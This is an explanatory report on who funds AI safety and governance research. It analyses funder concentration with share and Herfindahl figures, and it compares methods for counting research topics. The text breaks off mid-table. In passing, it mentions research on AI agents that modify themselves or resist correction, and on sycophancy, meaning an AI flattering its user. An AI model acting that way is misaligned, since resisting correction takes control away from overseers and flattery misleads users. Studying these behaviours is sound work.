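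For the current year, the lists are much less reliable. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone. In November, the public lists of the same two funds showed only about $287 million for all of 2026. Someone repeating Barnes's analysis this autumn would have missed more money than the database listed.

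A better method is to compare yearly totals after the same delay. Barnes's $62.1 million for 2022 came from a database that had allowed almost two years for that year's grants to be entered. The fair comparison for the 2024 total as of October 2024 is the 2022 total as of October 2022, which requires archived copies of the database. Without those, it is safest to leave out the most recent year.

Differences in scope may also explain part of the gap between Barnes's total and the funder's, and these would not disappear with time. Barnes used a label in the database, while Coefficient Giving's figures seem to follow its own, unstated definition of technical safety giving. The two could differ, for example, over grants for AI information security, for which no one at the organisation was clearly responsible in those years.

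The database also generally omits money that Open Philanthropy directed from donors other than Good Ventures. According to Berger, such donors accounted for about 15 per cent of what the organisation raised or directed across all causes in 2024. If the $46 million includes any of their money, Barnes could not have found it in the database. The funder's two totals for 2024, $50 million and $46 million, also differ, and it has not explained why.

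### The same money under different categories

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* records two grants totalling $2,381,609 for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy filed them under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so Barnes, who searched a different label, did not count them. Adding them to his total would lower the share for evaluations from 68 to 63 per cent.

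Broader definitions of a grant category change the results more. Coefficient Giving committed a combined $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The table compares spending on evaluations and benchmarks with each possible total for 2024.

| What counts as the total | Evaluations and benchmarks | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grants in Barnes's count | $19 million | $28 million | 68% |
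| The same, plus the MATS grants | $19 million | $30.4 million | 63% |
| Technical safety, March 2026 figure | $25 million | $46 million | 54% |
| Technical safety, March 2025 figure | $25 million | $50 million | 50% |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $25 million | $168 million | 15% |

A critic could accurately cite the top row, and a defender the bottom one. The two middle figures are the best available measure of what Open Philanthropy paid technical researchers to work on, and they still show about half the money going to one kind of work. The bottom row measures something different, because much of the money in it paid for training people and not for research on any topic.

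Growth rates also depend on the definition. From 2024 to 2025, technical safety giving grew 3.4-fold, while giving in the wider group doubled. If the wider group includes all technical safety giving, technical safety's share of the group's total rose from 27 to 45 per cent.

### Why nobody has done this for governance

Barnes mostly sorted grants by title, which would fail for general support grants because their titles don't name a research topic. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GovAI includes $6.5 million in general support from 2023 and 2024. The one entry whose title names a topic is for a workshop on compute strategy.

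Reading a grant's description sometimes helps to identify its topic. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* lists $443,732 under the title "AI Governance Research (2025)", which is too broad for sorting by topic. The stated purpose is research on the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies, so an analyst could file the grant under international governance or split it between that and a category for company behaviour. The longer description mentions only the international project, which favours the first option.

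An analyst would also have to decide what counts as governance. Some of the benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded were already helping the US and UK governments measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics, according to Berger. The methods are technical, but a good deal of this research would count as governance if classified by its use, because policymakers need such tests, as Leicht argues. Reclassifying the $25 million as governance would halve the 2024 total for technical safety and make evaluations a large governance topic.

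Epoch AI is just as hard to categorize. Berger describes its work under the governance and policy team, Muehlhauser cited it as basic knowledge production, and much of its work is benchmarking. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended a further $68 million for it over three years. That sum is large enough for an analyst's choice of category to change the funder's apparent priorities.

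Subtraction can't give even a governance total, because the available figures don't cover the same grants. The two funds' lists for 2025 come to $409 million, and Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building. As Manifund points out, the $351 million is more than the database shows for the entire main AI fund. The $58 million difference could therefore be well above or well below what governance received.

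Money from other donors also distorts counts based on the public database, and the distortion may be worse for governance than for technical work. In 2024, a critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own governance and policy team. His team also regularly recommended right-of-centre policy groups to other funders, and some of these groups were a poor fit for Good Ventures. The database would therefore probably understate how much Open Philanthropy did for right-of-centre groups.

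The best starting point for a topic count is probably the set of grants from Open Philanthropy's 2024 request for proposals on AI governance, which covered six subject areas. These grants include the Carnegie grant. Applicants had to propose particular projects, so the entries are more likely to name a topic than those for general support. But Open Philanthropy chose the six areas, so the topic shares within this set would partly reflect what it had asked for.

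## How much of the field's money comes from one funder?

Grant lists rarely name a research topic, but they nearly always give an amount, a recipient and a year. That is enough to measure how concentrated the money is. The simplest measure is the largest funder's share:

*largest funder's share = grants from the largest funder ÷ grants from all funders*

This ignores who supplies the rest. If one funder gives 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent could come from a single rival or from forty small donors, and a researcher looking for a second source of money would face very different prospects. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H, captures the difference (each s is one funder's share):

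*H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. If one funder gives 60 per cent of the money and another gives the rest, H is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the rest comes instead from forty donors giving 1 per cent each, H is 0.6² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364. H is 1 for a field with one funder and 1/n for a field with n equal funders, so 1/H is the number of equal funders that would give the same concentration. Economists mostly use the index for markets, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 0.18.

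For a single organisation, the equivalent is the dependence ratio:

*dependence ratio = income from one funder ÷ total income*

### The 2025 figures

Manifund's bulletin lists what each AI safety funder gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) directed $35 million and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, directed $30 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gave about $15 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million, Manifund itself $6 million and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) $1.2 million.

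These add up to $566.2 million, so Coefficient Giving's share was 72 per cent. H is 0.54, slightly more concentrated than a field split equally between two funders. Coefficient Giving's squared share accounts for 0.52 of that and the other seven funders for only 0.02, so the index adds little information to the share here.

The small figures are the least certain. AISTOF's figure is an estimate, because the fund publishes no yearly totals. Schmidt's is the value of one programme, whose 27 projects it announced in February 2025. The LTFF's figure does cover 2025, although the fund had given $5 million to $6 million a year until then. But even if the four smallest funders each gave twice as much as the table shows, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 68 per cent.

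Double counting matters even less for 2025. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund's platform, so that money may be in both rows. Removing it raises Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point. BlueDot, a training organisation that passes on some of Coefficient Giving's money, made almost no grants until 2026.

The most important figure is Coefficient Giving's own, which combines $324.3 million from its main AI fund with $85 million from its broader fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the $85 million may have nothing to do with AI. Using the main fund alone gives a share of 67 per cent and an H of 0.48. Including grants missing from the public list would raise the share again.

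A funder's share in a single year also depends on the timing of large grants. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That grant was larger than SFF's total giving that year. Open Philanthropy's share was only 57 per cent in McAleese's totals for 2023, and including more funders than his three would lower it further.

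Manifund also lists what thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the $1.85 billion total, or 54 per cent. H falls to 0.33, about what it would be with three equal funders. Much of the fall comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without its expected $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62 per cent. Most of the other large funders are already well known. In July, Manifund said that AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

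The 2026 figures are much less certain than those for 2025. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, and if a fifth of it went to biosecurity, for example, the funder's share of AI safety money would be 48 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

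### What belongs in the total?

The bulletin leaves the 2025 figure blank for Astralis, a foundation that funds AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia. Astralis gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or roughly $20 million a year. The table also excludes the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which granted $7.08 million in 2025, and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. McAleese put that spending at about $32 million a year for four companies, an estimate that is probably too low by now.

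| What the total includes | Total | Coefficient Giving's share | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's 2025 table | $566 million | 72% | 0.54 |
| The same, plus Astralis | $586 million | 70% | 0.51 |
| The same, plus FLI and company safety teams | $625 million | 65% | 0.45 |
| The same, but only Coefficient Giving's main AI fund | $541 million | 60% | 0.38 |
| Manifund's expected figures for 2026 | $1,852 million | 54% | 0.33 |

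All of these totals are for AI safety, and much of the money pays for technical research. A total for governance research would leave out most of Schmidt's grants, which go to academic science, but would still include Astralis, whose grantees include the Simon Institute and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Coefficient Giving's share of governance funding can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include a total for its governance grants.

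Critics such as Müller and Spielkamp would also want to count funders concerned with the harm AI already does. In one such programme, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, ten philanthropies together offer $10 million for American communities that want a say in how AI affects education, work and the arts. For example, teachers might convene an assembly to write AI guidelines for schools, or workers might organise around enforceable standards for workplace AI.

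Adding that $10 million to the 2026 total would lower Coefficient Giving's share by only about a third of a percentage point. The money may not belong in the total, because although much of the work Humanity AI will fund is AI governance, it excludes projects that are primarily research.

Counting the other grants of those ten philanthropies, and grants from foundations that don't specialise in AI, would lower the share further. The Packard Foundation, for instance, gave $300,000 in 2025 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the bulletin has no row for it. It would take a further $252 million from other sources to bring Coefficient Giving's 2025 share down to half.

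Government and company money could supply some of that, though the examples in the bulletin mostly pay for technical work. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. The UK AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Counting these would lower Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety money but would not help much in working out who pays for policy research.

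### Weiss-Blatt's totals

The best-known attempt to add up this money comes from a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has spent years mapping organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and considered Moskovitz's organisation by far the largest donor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

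Weiss-Blatt's total depends heavily on $665 million that she attributes to FLI. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left this money out. She raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

The $665 million is the cryptocurrency donation FLI received in 2021, which it has been spending slowly. FLI's 2025 grants came to about 1 per cent of the donation. Counting the full donation shows how much donors have committed, but FLI's spending is a better measure of what paid for research in a given period.

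Counting FLI's donation can change which funder is largest. In McAleese's running totals, Open Philanthropy accounts for $336 million of $431 million, or 78 per cent. Adding FLI's donation brings the total to $1,096 million, which lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 31 per cent and gives FLI 61 per cent, although few people in AI governance would call FLI the field's main funder.

Regranted money and planned future spending can also inflate such a total. Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for 2026 is nearly three times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023, so including it would give one year's plans more weight than the years in which most of the field's current researchers chose their topics.

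### Separate funders, shared donors

Some of these funds share a donor. Besides his $29 million for SFF's main 2026 round, Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors jointly fund applications. Moving both sums to Coefficient Giving's row raises its 2026 share from 54 to 56 per cent and H from 0.33 to 0.35.

Some of the people who choose grants have also worked with more than one funder. The founder of AISTOF sits on an advisory board for Schmidt's AI safety programme, and the head of the LTFF's successor fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The former head of Schmidt's programme now works at the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving describes AISTOF and Longview as independent of it but offers to connect donors with both, so some of the money in their rows may come from donors Coefficient Giving advised.

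One funder's grants can reflect many people's opinions. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI-focused teams. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants. If those 40 people disagree enough, SFF's money may support a wider range of topics than readers would expect from a single donor.

Donors with different views may still depend on the same stocks. Chen suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, and Stan argues that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If AI stocks crashed, several funders might cut their grants at once, and H would not reflect that risk beforehand. A related worry is that a funder of AI policy might profit from the companies the policy affects. To address this, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it would by default donate its stakes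 in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

### How much do individual organisations depend on it?

A field could have one dominant funder while every organisation in it had several funders, or it could have many funders while each organisation relied on one. To calculate a dependence ratio, researchers take the funder's grants from its public list and the recipient's income from its accounts or tax return. The income is often harder to find. For example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University, so its income is included in the accounts of the whole university. Income is also hard to find for a group that receives its grants through another charity.

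Grant records alone can show how much other income an organisation would need for one funder to provide less than half of its total. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to the think tank IAPS works out at about $5.8 million a year. That is over half of IAPS's income unless IAPS received more than $11.5 million a year in total.

The records include $6.5 million of general support from Open Philanthropy to GovAI in 2023 and 2024. If GovAI spent it evenly over those two years, its total income would have had to exceed $6.5 million a year for Open Philanthropy's share to be less than half. The threshold may be lower, since some of the money may have been for later years.

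BlueDot isn't a research group, but Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant is roughly 36 per cent of the $71 million it has raised. The true share could be higher, because Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot another grant in September 2026 when it handed over a programme for people changing careers.

Open Philanthropy has given the Safe AI Forum $1.17 million in two grants, and the Packard Foundation has given it $450,000 for its dialogues. Open Philanthropy's share of that total is 72 per cent, which would be an overestimate if the records omit any other donors.

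An organisation may depend on a funder other than Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, names Tallinn as the primary funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies. It also reports that the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind a widely signed statement on existential risk, got nearly half its operating revenue from one source.

An organisation can also depend on a funder indirectly, through an intermediary. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a technical safety group. Coefficient Giving also funds CSET. Suppose a think tank gets 40 per cent of its income directly from one funder and 20 per cent from an intermediary that gets half of its own income from the same funder. Attributing half of the intermediary's money to the funder raises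 the funder's share of the think tank's income from 40 to 50 per cent.

Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. This matters especially to policy groups, because their donors affect how others see them. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having recognisably European donors.

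A grantee that sticks to this limit can't accept more from Good Ventures than it raises elsewhere, so each extra dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches too. When a grantee is at the limit, a small donor moves about twice what it gives, and may have more say over which organisations grow than its share of the total suggests. But Coefficient Giving was describing what grantees want, in an appeal to new donors, and gave no figures for how many stay within the limit.

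### What a large share can and can't tell us

Other funders provide 28 per cent of the money, but a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can't always apply for it. Of the seven other funders in the 2025 table, Manifund marks only three (SFF, its own platform and the LTFF's successor) as accepting general applications. Those three gave $42 million in 2025, about 7 per cent of the total. Schmidt and Longview have periodic calls for proposals, but Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives. Researchers therefore have a reason to guess what Coefficient Giving wants and propose it.

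An organization can have a reason to please a funder without doing so. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Tallinn, SaferAI's main funder, also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its ratings method. The article objects to this arrangement whatever the ratings are, but concedes that three downgrades suggest they aren't simply friendly.

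We can work out how much a funder's share could matter for topics. Let *s* be the funder's share of all the money, *f* the fraction of its money that goes to some topic, and *r* the fraction of everyone else's money that goes to the same topic. The topic's share of all the money is then *sf* + (1 − *s*)*r*. If the funder vanished and the others carried on exactly as before, the topic's share would be *r*. The difference is:

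*direct effect on a topic's share of the money = s × (f − r)*

With *s* at 72 per cent, a funder that puts half its money into a topic on which the others spend 30 per cent of theirs raises that topic's share by 0.72 × 20, or about 14 percentage points. If it divides its money as the others do, it makes the field bigger without changing the mix of topics. A funder with 5 per cent of the money that spends it all on a topic nobody else supports raises that topic's share from zero to 5 per cent.

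This last case is a reason to look at small funders too. Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits for AI, off-switches and certificates for data centres. These are all governance topics, and far more specific than "catastrophic risk". SFF accounted for only 6 per cent of the money in the 2025 table, but it could still provide much of the funding for one of these topics.

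If the baseline is the same money from a donor with different priorities, *r* becomes the fraction that donor would have spent on the topic. The formula also leaves out reactions, such as other funders filling the gap, or researchers paid by others choosing topics in the hope of a future grant from the largest funder. It also describes money rather than research, which is what the critics complain about, and a professor whose university pays her salary may write the same papers with or without a grant.

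Concentration figures supply only *s*. To find *f* and *r*, one needs to know what the funded and unfunded researchers actually worked on.

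## Which topics does AI governance research cover, and how are they counted?

Counts of the literature differ widely on which topics researchers work on. One review of conference papers on responsible AI found six themes, and catastrophic risk wasn't one of them. In another count of conference papers, AI safety made up 45 per cent.

Much of this disagreement comes from choices the researchers made before counting: which corpus (collection of documents) to search, how to filter out irrelevant papers, how to assign the rest to topics, and how much weight to give each paper.

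### Choosing and filtering the papers

For *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023), Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues searched four conferences on AI ethics and on how people use computers for the phrases "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI". They kept 164 papers and grouped them under six themes: governance, fairness, explainability, human flourishing, privacy and security. Most of the work fell under the first three.

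The themes came from the papers' own wording, so catastrophic risk could have been one of them. But researchers who worry about catastrophe more often call their subject "AI safety" or "alignment" (making AI systems behave as people intend). The keyword search would have missed many of their papers even if one of these conferences had published them.

Keyword searches can also return irrelevant papers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, counted research on the kinds of AI system that the European Union's AI Act prohibits or treats as high-risk. In October 2024 they searched Web of Science, an index of mostly peer-reviewed research. More than 220,000 records mentioned AI, and about 6,000 of those also mentioned governance or regulation. Adding keywords for nine categories of AI system gave 1,048 results. After reading titles and abstracts,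 they kept 558, or 510 after removing papers that appeared in more than one category.

Education and training was the largest category, with 186 papers. Subliminal manipulation had 75, while worker management and the exploitation of vulnerable people had 64 each. Social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour or personal traits, had only two.

Some of the education papers probably aren't about governance. "Self-regulated learning", which means students managing their own studies, is among the most common author keywords in the final set. A search for "regulation" finds it, and Kim and colleagues screened papers for relevance to the type of AI system, which wouldn't necessarily remove a paper about study habits. They also found only a small cluster of keywords linked to "governance", although it was one of their search terms.

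The count of two papers on social scoring is doubtful for the opposite reason. The search required the phrase "social behavior" or "personal trait", so it would have missed a paper on China's social credit system that used neither. The low count is therefore better evidence of narrow search terms than of low interest among researchers.

This study has no category for catastrophic risk either. The Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, but the nine categories cover uses of AI such as policing and hiring. The study is therefore not evidence that governance researchers neglect catastrophic risk, because it would have shown no work on that topic whatever the researchers were studying.

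### Assigning topics by hand

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read the papers themselves. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and a similar index, Scopus, for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added 117 papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. Two rounds of screening reduced 2,783 papers to 383.

These papers were sorted by the kind of risk each addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data that make an image classifier unreliable. Next came lack of monitoring, system misspecification, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and non-stationary distributions (data that changes over time). The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, includes theoretical work on AI agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers that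 discuss existential risk directly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than its association with existential risk suggests, which is a fair description of the peer-reviewed literature. But their search for "robust" returns a lot of ordinary machine-learning research, and they left out most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they acknowledge are central to some communities. Existential risk could be a large topic on those forums even if it is the smallest in journals. They also didn't search for terms about law or policy, so their result is only indirect evidence about governance.

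The study's funders were Schmidt Sciences, which also funds technical AI safety research, and British public bodies.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accept that their judgement affected the labels, but think the effect is minimal because they coded so many papers. A large number of papers helps with random mistakes, but not with a tendency the coders share, such as filing borderline papers under robustness.

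The usual check is for two people to label the same papers independently and then calculate Cohen's kappa:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Suppose two coders each put 10 per cent of papers under catastrophic risk. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of papers, mostly by both saying no. If they agree on 90 per cent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44, which is mediocre. High raw agreement on a rare topic can therefore hide a lot of disagreement about which papers belong to it. Kappa does not detect a bias that both coders share, so it helps if they come from different parts of the field.

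### Letting a topic model find the topics

A topic model is a program that sorts documents without being given a list of topics. One popular method, BERTopic, usually works like this:

1. A language model converts each document into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The program compresses each list to a handful of numbers, because grouping works badly with hundreds.
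3. A clustering algorithm groups documents whose numbers are close together. It leaves documents that don't fit anywhere unassigned.
4. The program scores the words in each cluster to find the ones that distinguish it from the others.
5. A person reads the top words and some of the documents, and gives the cluster a name.

In simplified form, the score in step 4 is:

*score = count in this cluster × log(1 + A ÷ count in all clusters)*

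Suppose A, the average number of words per cluster, is 10,000, and "chip" appears 200 times in one cluster and 250 times overall. Its score is 200 × log(41), or about 743. "Policy" appears 300 times in the same cluster but 6,000 times overall, so its score is about 294. "Chip" ranks higher although it appears less often, and the researcher might name the cluster "export controls" or "compute governance".

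Researchers have no correct set of clusters to compare their results with, but they can measure coherence, which is how often a topic's top words appear together in the same documents. They can also add an unrelated word to each topic's top words and test whether people spot it. Running the program again with different settings is particularly important for topic shares, because a larger minimum cluster size can merge a small topic into a bigger one. Topic shares also depend on whether unassigned documents are included in the total. If 30 per cent of papers are unassigned, a topic with 14 per cent of all papers has 20 per cent of the assigned ones.

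Researchers have mostly used topic models on government documents. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists studies of 12 national AI strategies, of China's data governance policies over time, and of the differences between Chinese, EU and US policy. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) combines topic modelling with manual reading. The same models would work on research papers and think-tank reports, but BERTopic normally puts each document in one cluster, so it is poorly suited to reports that cover several topics. An older method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and could record a report as, say, 60 per cent export controls and 40 per cent international agreements.

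### Asking a language model to classify papers

If researchers already have a list of topics, they can give it to a language model along with each paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

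One study searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that used terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". Adding material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites brought the total to 9,439 papers. The study then kept only papers containing at least one of 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "risk" and "evaluation", which removed about half. A language model classified the remaining papers by title and abstract, identifying 1,178 as being about safety and reliability.

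The model then put each of these papers in exactly one of eight categories and gave a reason for its choice:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before deployment
- risks after deployment, including addictive or manipulative products
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Allowing only one category per paper can distort the shares. A test for racial bias in a hiring tool fits both "testing and evaluation" and "ethics and bias", and if the model usually chooses testing, ethics will look less studied than it is. Strauss and colleagues had a similar problem when the model filed several papers on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter its user, under alignment and other headings, so they counted those papers separately using keywords.

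They don't report how often the model agreed with a human reader. They also call the classifier o3-mini in some places and o4-mini or 4o-mini in others, which makes the count harder to repeat.

To check such a classifier, researchers label some papers by hand and calculate two error rates: how many papers on a topic the model misses, and how many other papers it wrongly includes. Suppose 10 per cent of papers are about catastrophic risk. The model recognises 90 per cent of those but also wrongly includes 5 per cent of the rest. It will then report a share of 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 13.5 per cent. Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true figure:

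*true share = (reported share − wrongly included rate) ÷ (recognised rate − wrongly included rate)*

In the example, that is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10 per cent again. Researchers studying funders should estimate the error rates separately for funded and unfunded papers. If grantees tend to mention catastrophe at the start of abstracts about more mundane topics, the model will include too many of their papers and exaggerate the difference between the groups.

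### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly take place before a model is released to the public. Companies paid less attention to bias over time, and by the end of the period universities did almost all the research on it. Policy and governance was a low priority for companies throughout.

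These results depend partly on how the papers are weighted. Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which credits each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This reduces the 1,178 safety papers to 693, because the remaining credit belongs to authors at other institutions. By this measure, about 17 per cent of company papers and 12 per cent of university papers were on safety and reliability.

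Weighting by citations reverses the overall comparison. The companies wrote 30 per cent of the generative AI papers in the sample but received 60 per cent of the citations. Citations show which work other researchers noticed, but a few papers can dominate the total. One of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions, has about 13,000 citations and seems to be missing from the data. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by about 73 per cent.

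The study found that, after weighting, only 4 per cent of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6 per cent of university papers (217 of 3,578) covered high-stakes uses and risks of deployed AI. These include medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

The percentages are shares of *all* generative AI papers. Many of the papers counted aren't safety research, because Strauss and colleagues found them with a separate keyword search. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers, for example, are about safety. Multiplying each group's size by its safety percentage gives roughly 114 papers for companies and universities together, or about 16 per cent of the 693 safety papers. The figure is rough because some papers may belong to more than one group, but it looks rather less bleak than 4 per cent.

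The comparison also treats companies and universities somewhat differently. Strauss and colleagues counted all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research posts as generative AI research, but counted a university paper only if it was in OpenAlex and used one of the search terms. A Stanford law professor's article on AI liability could have been left out if it mentioned only "artificial intelligence".

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to an "'x-risk' ideology" that they believe later spread to universities through centres such as CHAI at Berkeley. CHAI is one of Open Philanthropy's larger grantees, so this explanation resembles the critics' claim about funders. But the study compares employers and has no data on which philanthropists funded which papers, so it can't show whether grants to CHAI changed what anyone at Berkeley studied.

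The results do offer one reason for caution about the complaint that philanthropists made evaluations fashionable. Companies with commercial reasons to test their models also did a lot of testing research, so some of the interest would probably have existed anyway. (It isn't a clean comparison, since Open Philanthropy once funded OpenAI.)

Three philanthropies funded the study: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. None of them is among the eight funders in Manifund's AI safety figures for 2025.

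### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

The 45 per cent figure for AI safety comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found the relevant ones using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model. Of the 6,442 papers they kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

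By this count, safety research hadn't overtaken ethics research. But the near-tie depends on including FAccT and AIES, two conferences that specialise in ethics and published 1,473 papers in the period. If the count classed all of these as ethics papers, dropping the two conferences would raise safety's share from 45 to 58 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because some of the papers must have been filtered out or matched safety keywords.

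Roytburg and Miller also found that 83 per cent of co-authorships stayed within safety or within ethics, more than they would expect by chance. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers' labels were shuffled at random.

They also find that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few people hold the field together, because the figure is still 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration would therefore exist in any network where a few people write many papers, whatever they write about.

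The result here also depends on whether papers or authors are counted. Only 9 per cent of papers matched both sets of keywords, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers matched both across their work. Some of this difference is automatic, since each extra paper is another chance to match. Even so, many individuals have published in both areas.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that separate conferences, departments and funding streams sustain this divide. They didn't measure funding, and two groups with different training and interests might work separately even if they had all the same funders.

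### Research that the counts leave out

All of these studies rely mainly on journals, conferences or research databases. None appears to have counted the topics of think-tank reports, which is a serious gap because organisations such as GovAI, RAND and IAPS publish a good deal of their work that way. These organisations also received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so a count that excludes their reports will tend to understate how much research Open Philanthropy funded.

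OpenAlex contained none of Anthropic's papers. Without the material from company websites, Strauss and colleagues would have recorded no research from Anthropic, whose weighted total was 62 papers and 8,127 citations. Researchers could collect think tanks' publications from their websites in the same way.

Researchers measuring funder influence would also have to decide what counts as one publication. A think tank might release an 80-page report, a four-page summary and a blog post about the same research, and counting all three would count the same research three times and inflate the topic's share. Long reports also mention many topics in passing. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which covers 684 government documents and 24 types of risk, therefore records both whether a document mentions a risk and how much detail it gives. For nearly every risk,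 fewer than half the documents that mentioned it covered it well. Counting mentions alone would have misrepresented what the documents were about, and it could easily do the same for think-tank reports.

One can also count research before it is published. In a December 2026 post, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentors listed by four training programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes to see what established researchers want newcomers to work on.

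Fellowship lists are more up to date than journals and include work that may never become a paper. But a list doesn't show how many people joined or finished each project. All four programmes are about AI safety, so their lists are a poor guide to how much research there is on present harms. Open Philanthropy funded MATS, so its themes may already reflect the funder's choices and can't show what the field would look like without that funder.

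### How the definition changes the share

Kim and colleagues' search found about 6,000 papers that mentioned AI and either governance or regulation. The other numbers in this paragraph are invented. Suppose 200 of these papers are about catastrophic risk, and a narrower definition that covers only the governance of the most advanced AI models would keep 500 papers, including all 200. Suppose also that think tanks have published 300 reports on advanced AI, 200 of them about catastrophic risk.

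| Definition of AI governance research | Catastrophic risk's share, papers only | Catastrophic risk's share, papers and reports |
|---|---|---|
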